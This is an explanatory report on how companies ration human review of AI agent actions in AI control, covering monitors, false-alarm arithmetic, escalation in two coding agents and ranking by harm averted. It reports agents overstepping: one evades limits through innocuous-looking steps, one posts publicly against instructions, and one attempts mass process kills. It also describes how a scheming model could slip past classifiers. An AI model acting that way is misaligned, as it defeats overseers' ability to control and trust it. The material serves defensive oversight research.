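# Routing AI outputs to limited human review in AI control

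## Why human review of AI actions has to be rationed

Companies now let AI systems write code, move files and send messages on their own, and the systems take far more of these actions than people can check, so someone has to choose which ones get reviewed. A *routing rule* is a procedure that either lets each action pass or sends it to a human reviewer as it comes in. Ordinary quality control needs such rules because AI systems make mistakes, while AI control, a branch of AI safety research, needs them for the harder case where the system may be working against its reviewers.

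### What an agent does

The problem arises with AI agents. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent as a model that works out for itself how to reach a goal instead of following a fixed script. It plans, acts, looks at the result and adjusts, repeating this until it finishes or needs a person. In one example, a business traveller gives an agent photos of receipts. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks an expense category and submits the claim through the company's system. Ten receipts take about forty steps if nothing goes wrong. If the expense system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may stop to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy, and then change its plan accordingly.

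Each of those steps is an *action*. Many actions are tool calls, which are requests from the model to another program to read a file, run code or send an email. Some actions can do much more damage than others: filing the claim moves money, while reading a photograph changes nothing. The share of tools that act directly, by editing files, running code or executing financial transactions, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, according to Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*. A reviewer's unit of work is a *case*, which may be one action, one output such as a finished report, or a whole session from the first instruction to the last step. In the arithmetic below, a case is one action.

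Engineers cannot avoid reviewing an agent's actions by inspecting the agent once before they switch it on. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) compares agents with older automation such as trading software, which executes strategies that analysts wrote beforehand. Someone can read and test those strategies before the software runs. An agent chooses its actions during the run, based on its goal, its observations and the available tools. Engineers can still learn from tests before release how the model tends to behave, but they cannot inspect the particular sequence of actions, because it does not exist until the agent takes it.

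### More actions than readers

Asking a person to approve every action works for small jobs. Users of Claude can set each kind of action to always allowed, blocked, or subject to approval, so that the agent can, for example, read a calendar freely but must ask before sending an invitation. Anthropic acknowledges that when a task takes dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to the approval prompts.

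Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people's oversight of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as users moving from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong. That interpretation is reasonable for a programmer running one agent. It is less reassuring for an organisation running hundreds, because someone has to be watching in order to intervene, and Foster points out that a problem in a continuously running agent may be discovered long after the decisions that caused it.

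*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents that act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can follow, and adds that the activity compounds with the number of agents. A proper review also takes more than a glance. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a reviewer who examines a short list of code changes from an agent whose tests have all passed. The record may not show whether the tests exercised the behaviour that matters, or whether the reviewer saw the riskiest decisions. Jarmak notes that review capacity in large organisations was already scarce before agents began proposing changes.

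The shortage of human review is worse in some deployments than in others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, few enough for a person to follow. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, Anthropic found that 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures are reassuring but uncertain, because Claude classified the calls from single tool calls, and a human "involved in some way" may not have read the action in question. Human involvement was also less common in harder work, at 67% of calls on highly complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest.

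OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents is at the other extreme. According to the technology news site IT Brief UK, an automated system covered tens of millions of internal runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. Many of these alerts came from deliberate tests by staff. At most one run in ten thousand reached human reviewers this way, and OpenAI could not plausibly have hired enough people to read the rest.

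Restricting what an agent can do reduces the number of actions that need review, so it makes sense to apply restrictions first. A company can confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that contains its mistakes, or give it an allowlist of commands it may run without asking. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that such measures already cover many commands and leave only a small share of actions for its automated classifier to judge. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that restrictions don't replace monitoring, because they presuppose that someone can predict the failures, and monitoring is meant to catch the failures nobody predicted. An agent also needs some permissions to be useful, and the actions that remain after sandboxing tend to be the consequential ones.

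### A hundred checks for ten thousand actions

In a hypothetical company, AI agents carry out 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful, and human reviewers can check 100. Those 100 checks are the company's *review budget* (also called an audit budget), which is the number of cases or minutes that human reviewers can handle in a period. At five minutes a case, 100 checks take 8 hours and 20 minutes, a long working day for one person. Checking all 10,000 would take about 833 hours, a full day's work for more than a hundred people.

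Real systems can need far more review than a 1% budget allows. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares two systems whose accuracy without human review differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 29.6% of its work and the other 39.2%. If those shares applied to the invented company, it would need about 3,000 checks a day with one system and 4,000 with the other, and it could not predict that difference from the accuracy figures alone.

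Suppose that the company's reviewers draw their 100 cases by lot, which makes the exercise a *random audit*. Each harmful action then has a 1% chance of landing in the sample. With ten harmful actions a day, the expected catch is

10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a day,

or one harmful action every ten days. The chance of catching at least one on any given day is about 1 − 0.99¹⁰, which comes to 9.6%. Over those ten days the agents take 100 harmful actions, and on average 99 of them go unread. The reviewers may well do worse than the average, too: in roughly 37% of ten-day stretches they find nothing at all. And this is with reviewers who recognise harm every time they see it.

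If the company picks actions to review at random, the number of harmful actions it catches rises only in proportion to its staff. With twice the reviewers, it would find a harmful action every five days. To catch half of the harmful actions, it would have to review half of all actions, or 5,000 a day, with fifty times its present staff. To catch more on the same budget, a routing rule needs some information about which actions are likely to be harmful.

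### Monitors, scores and alarms

That information usually comes from a *monitor*, an automated checker that is often another AI model. The monitor reads each action and gives it a *suspicion score*, a number for how likely the action is to be harmful or how serious the harm would be. At the invented company, it might give 3 out of 100 to an action that reads a calendar and 85 to one that deletes a backup nobody asked the agent to touch. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes about the simplest rule for using these scores, which is to let every action below a fixed threshold proceed and send the rest to a person. A company can also rank the day's actions by score and review them from the top until the review budget runs out.

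*Escalation* means passing a case to a slower, more expensive and more reliable checker, sometimes through several stages, and ultimately to a human. Anthropic runs automated classifiers that look for policy violations in its models' outputs. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the company cut the extra computation this required from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and reserving the heavier analysis for the small share it flagged. Human review is the most expensive stage of escalation. According to Foster, an escalation policy has to weigh the delay and attention an interruption takes against the risk that an agent left alone makes an irreversible error.

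Two rates describe how well a monitor works at a given threshold. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases it flags. If the company's monitor flags 8 of the 10 harmful actions and 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, its detection rate is 80% and its false alarm rate is about 1%. Even with rates this good, it flags 108 actions, which is more than the review budget of 100, and 100 of those 108 are harmless.

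Most of the monitor's alarms are false because the *base rate*, the share of all actions that are harmful, is only 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even the small fraction of them that the monitor flags outnumbers the harmful actions it catches. If the base rate were 1%, the same monitor would flag 80 harmful actions and 99 harmless ones out of 10,000. The example fixes the invented company's base rate, but a real company has to estimate its own, and it can't just count the alarms that turn out to be right because the monitor misses some of the harm. Computer security teams have long worked under these conditions. Srikumar and Nguyen write that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones.

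Lowering the threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. Turan measured this tradeoff on 125 actions of a coding agent, most of them ambiguous, disguised or misleading on purpose. Fixed rules scored the clear cases and a language model scored the others. A threshold low enough to catch every dangerous action also sent nearly all the safe ones to a person. Turan also weighted each kind of error, counting the worst kind of miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Under those weights, the best policy was to escalate almost everything.

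These figures shouldn't be applied to ordinary traffic, because the set is small, one person labelled it, and about two thirds of its actions counted as dangerous, compared with one in a thousand at the invented company. But the difficulty with prices also applies to ordinary traffic. A company can conclude from them that escalating almost everything is worth the annoyance, but it still can't do so with only 100 checks a day. Even if it could, it might not want to, because reviewers tire. Turan compares a guard that escalates five actions a day with one that escalates five hundred, and argues that the second may be less safe.

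### Accidental errors and deliberate ones

A suspicion score is only as reliable as the monitor that produces it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their own companies, and warns that human operators may then struggle to understand and verify the oversight. A monitor that is a copy of the agent it checks may share that agent's flaws. Developers can instead use a *trusted monitor*, one that its operators judge unlikely to collude with the system it checks, often because it is a weaker model. The invented company might have last year's smaller model read the actions of this year's larger one. However, a weaker model may fail to understand what the stronger one is doing, and Foster raises the same doubt about less capable supervisors of any kind, human or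 machine.

The question of whether a monitor can be trusted belongs to *AI control*, the study and practice of safeguards that should hold even if the model works against them. Alignment tries to give a model aims that its developers would endorse, but control researchers do not have to settle whether it has succeeded. Their working assumption is that the model would do harm if it could, and they ask whether the monitoring, permissions and human review around it would still prevent the harm or catch it in time. The assumption may be false for a particular model, in which case the company has more protection than it needs. But Casper and Mindermann count AI behaviour that undermines control among the major practical challenges for safety testing today.

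*Learning to defer* is a mature line of research that addresses the same shortage of human attention under the milder assumption that the AI's errors are accidental. It trains a rule that decides, case by case, whether the AI or a human expert should answer. For example, a system that reads X-rays might hand some of them to a radiologist. It does badly on blurred images because they are hard to read, whether or not anyone plans to check its answers. A rule fitted to its past errors can therefore predict which images the radiologist should see. AI control cannot rely on past errors in this way, because a *strategic system*, one that may choose its actions with the review in mind, need not go wrong where it went wrong before. The invented company's ten harmful actions will cluster where the work is difficult if they are accidents, but if they are deliberate, they may occur wherever the agent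 expects the hundred checks not to fall.

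## Deciding what gets reviewed, when, and by whom

Before a monitor can score anything, the company has to decide how much of an agent's work counts as one case and whether the agent must wait for the verdict. These decisions largely set how many cases there are to read and determine whether a reviewer who finds harm can still prevent it.

### One action or a whole session

A reviewer can judge a single action quickly and stop only that action. At the invented company, she might see a command that deletes a folder, check it against the user's request, and refuse it. But she can't see where the action is leading. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, used inside OpenAI, that was built to work alone for very long periods. It sometimes got around limits on its work through steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI suspended access and built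 a monitor that reads the whole session as it grows. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who resumes the work if the alarm was false.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. The test was limited because OpenAI had designed the safeguards after seeing those incidents, and a replayed model does not always repeat its original actions.

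Reading whole sessions also has drawbacks. Suppose the invented company's agents work in sessions of 40 actions, about the length of the expense claim with ten receipts, so its 10,000 daily actions make 250 sessions. If the ten harmful actions fall in different sessions, 4% of sessions contain harm, compared with 0.1% of actions. But a reviewer who spends 30 minutes on a session has only 45 seconds for each action, and could easily miss one bad command among 39 ordinary ones. If she waits for the session to finish, the command has already run.

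A monitor's error rates also depend on whether they are measured per action or per session. If errors are independent, a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action gives a 1 − 0.996⁴⁰, or about 15%, chance of at least one false alarm in a session of 40 actions. Detection rates are also higher per session, because a monitor that reads every action has many chances to catch a harmful session. Readers need to know which unit each published rate uses before comparing them.

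What counts as a single action is itself a design choice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a classifier approves or blocks the coding agent's actions in the user's place. The classifier treats a chain of joined commands as one action and judges its real effect, regardless of how the agent worded it. As well as checking single actions as they arise, the classifier reviews a longer record when the agent delegates work to a second agent. It checks the assignment first, then reads the second agent's full history of actions when the results come back. If it flags a problem at that last check, the system adds a warning to the results but does not discard them.

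### Before the action runs, or afterwards

Only review before an action can prevent harm outright, but it makes the agent wait. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends mainly on whether someone could undo the action later. Claude Code's auto mode lets Claude edit files inside the user's project without a check, because version control keeps earlier versions and the user can inspect the changes afterwards. Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand computing pods and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran, when the harm could still be prevented.

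Reversing an action may not reverse its effects. OpenAI's long-running model posted a research result to a public code repository, although its user had told it to post only to Slack. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several participants in the public contest had already seen the method and later used it.

The choice can be put as a comparison. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *L* the loss that a reviewer could prevent beforehand but not repair afterwards, and *c* the cost of holding the action, including the reviewer's time. A company should hold the action when

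*p* × *L* > *c*.

If an action has a 0.1% chance of causing a permanent loss of $50,000, the expected loss is $50, so a check that costs $10 is worth it. If a backup would reduce the loss to $500, the expected loss is only 50 cents, and the action can go ahead without the check. This calculation assumes the reviewer always recognises harm. If the reviewer recognises harm only half the time, the benefit of holding the action for review is also halved.

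People may be able to check every irreversible action. These actions made up 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's large sample. At that rate, the invented company would have 80 a day, within its budget of 100 reviews. But it would need its own reliable way to recognise them before they ran.

Users also find ways to avoid waiting. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had told its coding agent to run any command beginning with "python" without asking. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. A company that holds too many actions for approval may therefore end up reviewing fewer of them.

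Reviewing actions after they happen doesn't delay the agent. The reviewer can see how the action turned out, and the company can compare a full day's cases before choosing which to read. This kind of review suits reversible actions, and it can reveal a pattern of harm even when it is too late to stop the first instance.

### What a hundred checks a day costs

The invented company's budget of 100 checks needs more than one person once the working day is realistic. With two reviewers who each spend five hours a day on cases and handle ten an hour, the sum is

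2 × 5 × 10 = 100 cases a day.

At ten cases an hour, a reviewer has six minutes per case, which covers the five minutes of reading assumed earlier and one minute to record the decision. Reviewers spend the rest of the working day on meetings, breaks and following up their findings.

Each earlier choice changes this number. If two people must agree on every case, the same staff can handle 50. If the company sends them whole sessions that take 30 minutes each, they can read 20. With harm in 4% of sessions, 20 random sessions would contain 0.8 harmful ones on average, while 100 random single actions would contain 0.1. Session review would therefore find eight times as many harmful cases, if reviewers missed nothing while spending 45 seconds on each action. Two consecutive five-hour shifts also leave 14 hours of the day uncovered, so an agent that needs approval at night waits until morning.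 When many cases arrive at once, some wait during the day too.

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running an agent on a bank's customer-service task. Tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, account for another 20 to 25%. Halving the cost of oversight would therefore cut variable costs by at least 35%, while halving the price of tokens would cut them by at most 12.5%. These figures come from the consultancy's own analysis of one kind of task and exclude fixed costs. They would not apply to writing code, which uses far more computation.

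McKinsey expects risk and functional experts to review 10 to 20% of an agent's runs when it onboards new bank customers. In one of its examples, an agent onboards 2,500 customers a year. If each customer takes one run, the experts would review 250 to 500 runs a year, or one or two per working day. The same share of the invented company's actions would be 1,000 to 2,000 a day. A bank can review a high share of runs here because it has few cases and each is worth a good deal. According to The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*, McKinsey suggested in a later report that banks check a sample of outputs instead of every one, but cautioned that in regulated banking functions this is a decision about compliance and risk as well as efficiency.

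These sums are based on using dedicated reviewers. Coding tools usually ask the user to approve commands instead. She needs no extra salary and knows what she meant by "clean up old branches", but she may not know what the proposed command would do. Trębacz and colleagues list lack of expertise and fatigue among the reasons users approve commands they don't fully understand. A security analyst would recognise the dangerous command but might have to ask whether the user wanted it.

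### Escalation in two coding agents

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have put a model between the agent and the person who used to approve its actions. OpenAI's Codex works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and, by default, blocks network access. It has to request permission to do anything outside those limits. In Auto-review mode, a separate model answers these requests.

Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 actions, which they call illustrative because the ratios depend on the work and the sandbox setup. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewing model checked the other 720, approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

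Three questions in 10,000 actions would hardly touch a budget of 100 checks. At that point the company is no longer short of reviewers, and its main worry is the harm that earlier stages let through. The share of harmful actions that Auto-review stops is

share that reach the reviewing model × share of those it denies.

OpenAI's tests measure the second factor. The model denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, such as by weakening security or doing something irreversible. It denied 99.3% of cases involving prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads. That figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. The researchers say the model allowed those cases mostly because it judged them not serious enough, and that colleagues often agreed. Drawing the sandbox boundary in the right place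 can matter as much as improving the model. If 7 of the invented company's 10 harmful actions crossed the boundary and the model denied 90% of them, it would stop 6.3, an overall detection rate of 63%.

Claude Code's auto mode also skips the check for routine actions, which are edits inside the project and uses of tools that cannot change anything, such as file search. Its classifier checks the rest in two passes. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, the same model reviews it again, reasoning at length before deciding. Anthropic measured the error rates on 10,000 real actions by its employees, 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

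| | Harmless actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second pass clears about 95% of the false alarms, but it also releases about 11% of the overstepping actions that the first had stopped. Whether to use it depends on how many actions people can review. If the invented company sent every flagged action to a person, the first pass alone would produce about 850 false alarms a day, far more than its reviewers could read. Using both passes would leave about 40 false alarms and 8 harmful actions, which fit comfortably into 100 checks, but the company would miss roughly one more harmful action a day. The 17% miss rate is a rough figure because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

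Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Attempts to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions did more harm than good.

The two reviewing models work from different evidence. OpenAI's Auto-review documentation describes a compact transcript that includes the agent's visible updates and tool outputs, but not its hidden reasoning. Anthropic's classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not argue for its own actions, and removed tool outputs because hostile instructions tend to enter through them. Restoring both worsened results on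 the overstepping cases. Without this material, though, the classifier sometimes cannot tell where a detail came from. If Claude tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether Claude looked up the job number or made it up.

Both systems hand over to a person only when a session keeps running into blocks, so a single blocked action does not trigger the handover, however serious it is. Auto mode returns the block to Claude with the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or ends the process if it is running without a user interface. Codex interrupts the agent's current turn after three denials in a row or ten among the last fifty reviews. A session-long total will eventually interrupt any session that lasts long enough. At a false alarm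 rate of 0.4%, harmless actions alone produce twenty blocks after about 5,000 checks. Codex's limit of ten denials in fifty reviews is a rate of 20%, and Auto-review normally denies roughly 1%, so chance would rarely trigger it.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans in August 2026, after tests that included a study of 1,053 paid testers. It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because a model graded the sessions and users chose their own mode, perhaps keeping manual approval for riskier work. Separately, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode's classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier's miss rate fell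 from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, and the improvement held up on attacks Anthropic had not seen.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% under Auto-review, so the sandbox and the reviewing model together stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with permission prompts bypassed, so the result is stronger evidence of the models' own resistance than of the classifier's effectiveness. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

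None of these results come from tests against a strategic system. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review should not be understood as a protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent. Auto-review judges only the requests that reach it, and a scheming model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. They recommend adding other kinds of monitoring, including of the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tuned its classifier mainly to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, and points out that blocking a dangerous action works whatever the motive. That is true once the classifier has recognised the danger, but its miss rate on 52 overeager actions is a poor guide to how often it would miss an action chosen to escape notice.

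### Cases that go to a person whatever their score

Some actions should go to a person even when the monitor doesn't flag them. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists actions that Claude Code never approves automatically, even when the user has bypassed the ordinary prompts. They include deleting critical folders and using any tool that the user or the organisation has marked as requiring a prompt. In Codex, requests to operate desktop applications still go to the user rather than to Auto-review. In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to outside destinations, and a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves.

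A bank's list would look different. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, a technology officer at the software company MongoDB, suggests that a suspected fraud case, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new counterparty may warrant human judgment, while assembling documents may not. His criteria are customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. A bank can usually judge the first three from the action itself, so it can write fixed rules for them that don't depend on a monitor's score. Pan adds that a checkpoint may be worth keeping for accountability even if its reviewers rarely intervene.

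The main legal duty in the European Union is Article 14 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*), which requires providers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. For most of these systems, the duty is to make oversight possible in proportion to the risk, not to have a person read every output.

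The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, whatever the system's confidence score. EU or national law can waive the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where requiring it would be disproportionate.

Article 14 does not yet apply. High-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by Annex I, which concerns products already subject to EU safety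 law. An ordinary coding agent would probably fall outside both groups, so its owner's policy would determine which cases a person must see.

Mandatory reviews come out of the same budget as other reviews. If the invented company requires a person to approve every large payment and its agents make 30 a day, 70 of its 100 daily checks remain for the cases its monitor scores as most suspicious. If two people must approve each payment, 40 remain. At 50 payments a day, the double approvals use all 100 checks, and the monitor's scores no longer affect what anyone reads.

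## Scoring actions and filling the review queue

After the mandatory reviews, the company has to use its monitor's scores to fill the rest of the queue. For simplicity, suppose no reviews are mandatory, so all 100 daily checks are available. The monitor has scored the day's 10,000 actions, ten of which are harmful, and the company must choose which 100 to send to the reviewers.

### How many flags are real

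The simplest list contains every action that scores above a threshold. How useful it is depends on the share of flagged actions that are truly harmful, which follows from the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* and the false alarm rate *f*. Of *N* actions, *Nb* are harmful, and the monitor flags *Nbd* of those. The other *N*(1 − *b*) are harmless, and it flags *N*(1 − *b*)*f* of them. So

share of flags that are harmful = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

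At the invented company, *b* is 0.001. If the monitor detects 60% of harmful actions and has a false alarm rate of 0.94%, it flags 6 harmful actions and about 94 harmless ones a day. These 100 flagged actions, 6% of them harmful, exactly fill the review budget. Reviewers who recognised every harmful action would find 6 a day, 60 times as many as they would by reviewing actions chosen at random.

When harm is rare, this share depends more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate. Halving the company's false alarms would raise the share from 6% to about 11%, while perfect detection with the same number of false alarms would raise it to just under 10%. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for a small computer network that logs a million records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces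 in ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 were evidence of an attack. Even a detector that caught every such record would need a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With 70% detection and the same false alarm rate, 58% would be real. If the false alarm rate were ten times higher, only 17% of the perfect detector's alarms would be real.

Axelsson thought that an officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore every alarm, even if there were few enough to investigate. He had no experiments from computer security to support this and relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships.

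A false alarm rate also means little without the volume of cases. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) considered a detector that wrongly flagged 0.37% of network packets, which is close to the best published results. At an organisation receiving about 120 million packets an hour, it would raise some 443,000 false alarms an hour. If each analyst handled 12 alarms an hour, the organisation would need almost 37,000 analysts on each shift. Counting whole network sessions instead of packets would reduce these numbers.

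Erbacher also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several different quantities. Most divide false alarms by all harmless cases, as the formula above does. Some divide them by all alarms, and a few papers put missed attacks in the numerator. The invented company's monitor has a false alarm rate of 0.94% under the first definition and 94% under the second, for the same flags. A buyer comparing two monitors therefore needs four counts for each: flagged harmful cases, unflagged harmful cases, flagged harmless cases, and unflagged harmless cases.

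### The budget sets the threshold

Lowering the threshold could cause the company to catch fewer harmful actions, even though the monitor would detect more. The monitor currently misses four harmful actions in ten. At a lower threshold, it might detect 90% of them with a false alarm rate of 5%. It would then flag 9 harmful actions and about 500 harmless ones, or about 508 in total. Reading them all at six minutes each would take 51 hours and require ten reviewers instead of two. If the two reviewers picked 100 of the 508 at random, they would expect to find 100 × 9/508, or about 1.8 harmful actions, which is fewer than a third as many as before.

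The budget therefore fixes the *operating point*, which is the threshold at which the company runs the monitor and the resulting pair of error rates. A 90% detection rate is of no use to the company if reaching it takes 508 checks. The company should compare monitors by how many harmful actions each one places in its top 100.

The reviewers can avoid the loss by ranking the flags and reading from the top. The 100 highest-scoring actions among the 508 are the same 100 that the higher threshold would have flagged, so they contain the same six harmful ones. Ranking also works when the number of actions changes. At the same base rate, the higher threshold would produce about 200 flags on a day with 20,000 actions, twice what the reviewers can read, and 50 on a day with 5,000, leaving half the budget unused. With a ranked list, the reviewers would have 100 cases to read on both days.

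Some evidence supports concentrating attention in this way. Jarmak cites one experiment, in an artificial setting, in which targeted escalation raised the detection rate by about 15% over blanket oversight at a 1% false alarm rate.

Security teams have also moved from thresholds to rankings. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* that hand-set thresholds usually produce too many or too few alerts, and recommend a ranked list instead. They tested several ways of ranking alerts on eight datasets, seven from simulated networks and one from a real company with a staged attack. Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. A random order scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

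Ranking alerts by their severity labels scored 0.72 on average, and on three of the eight datasets it did little or no better than chance. The best single signal, at 0.87, was the number of different kinds of alert on the same machine within about an hour. A weighted combination of five signals reached 0.92 on datasets the researchers had not used to choose the weights. For AI agents, a rule equivalent to the best single signal would raise an action's score if the monitor had detected other kinds of oddity in the same session. This might not work as well, because an agent's harmful action may be the only suspicious one in its session.

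An AUROC of 0.92 is also less impressive when the budget allows reviewers to read only 1% of actions, because a harmful action has, on average, 8% of the harmless ones ranked above it. At the invented company that is about 800 actions, while the reviewers stop at 100. The same average could come from a good result, with six harmful actions near the top and four far down, or a bad one, with all ten below the top 100. Uetz and colleagues chose AUROC because security teams differ in how much of the list they can read, but a company that knows its own budget can instead count the harmful actions that fall within it.

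Ranking is harder when actions have to wait for approval, because the company doesn't yet know what cases will come later in the day. It can compare each new score with past ones instead. *Hopper*, a system that looks for suspicious logins, does this for its harder cases, according to *After the Breach* (2024). It raises an alert if the new score ranks high enough among past scores, and the cut-off depends on how much time the analysts have. The invented company could send an action to a person if its score would be among the 3,000 highest of the past 30 days. This would average about 100 cases a day, though the number would vary.

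A strict hourly quota would be a worse solution. In *PixSim* (2026), a simulation of fraud in instant payments, flagging a fixed share of each hour's cases did worse than flagging cases above a cut-off probability of fraud. With analyst capacity halved, the share of losses was 40% under the quota and 31% under the cut-off. Fraud doesn't arrive at a steady rate, and more of the quota's alerts expired before an analyst reached them.

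Scoring an action before it runs also gives the monitor less information. When Uetz and colleagues allowed their two signals based on nearby alerts to use only earlier alerts, the average AUROC for those signals fell from 0.79 to 0.70. Reviewing at the end of the day therefore also allows a better ranking.

### Ranking by the harm a review can prevent

So far the list has treated all harmful actions as equal. They aren't, and a reviewer's time is better spent on an unlikely disaster than on a probable nuisance. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines the aim for security teams as covering as much of the threat as possible within the analysts' time. For AI actions, a reasonable version is to rank cases by

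(probability of harm × severity × chance that review changes the outcome) / minutes.

This is the expected harm averted per minute of review. As in the earlier test for holding an action, the third factor depends on whether the reviewer would recognise the harm and whether anyone could still prevent it. That factor is also small if a later safeguard would stop the action anyway.

Here are four of the invented company's cases, in order of probability. All the figures are made up.

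| Case | Probability of harm | Severity | Chance review changes the outcome | Minutes | Harm averted per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual refund, awaiting approval | 30% | $2,000 | 90% | 5 | $108 |
| Customer email, already sent | 20% | $50,000 | 2% | 4 | $50 |
| 40-step rewrite of billing code, not yet released | 10% | $30,000 | 80% | 30 | $80 |
| Change to database permissions, on hold | 4% | $100,000 | 50% | 10 | $200 |

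A reviewer with 15 minutes left who follows the order of probability will read the refund and the email, which together take nine minutes and avert an expected $740 of harm. The remaining six minutes aren't enough for either of the other cases. If she follows the last column, she first reads the permissions change, which the monitor gave the lowest probability of harm, and then the refund. These two take exactly 15 minutes and avert an expected $2,540 of harm.

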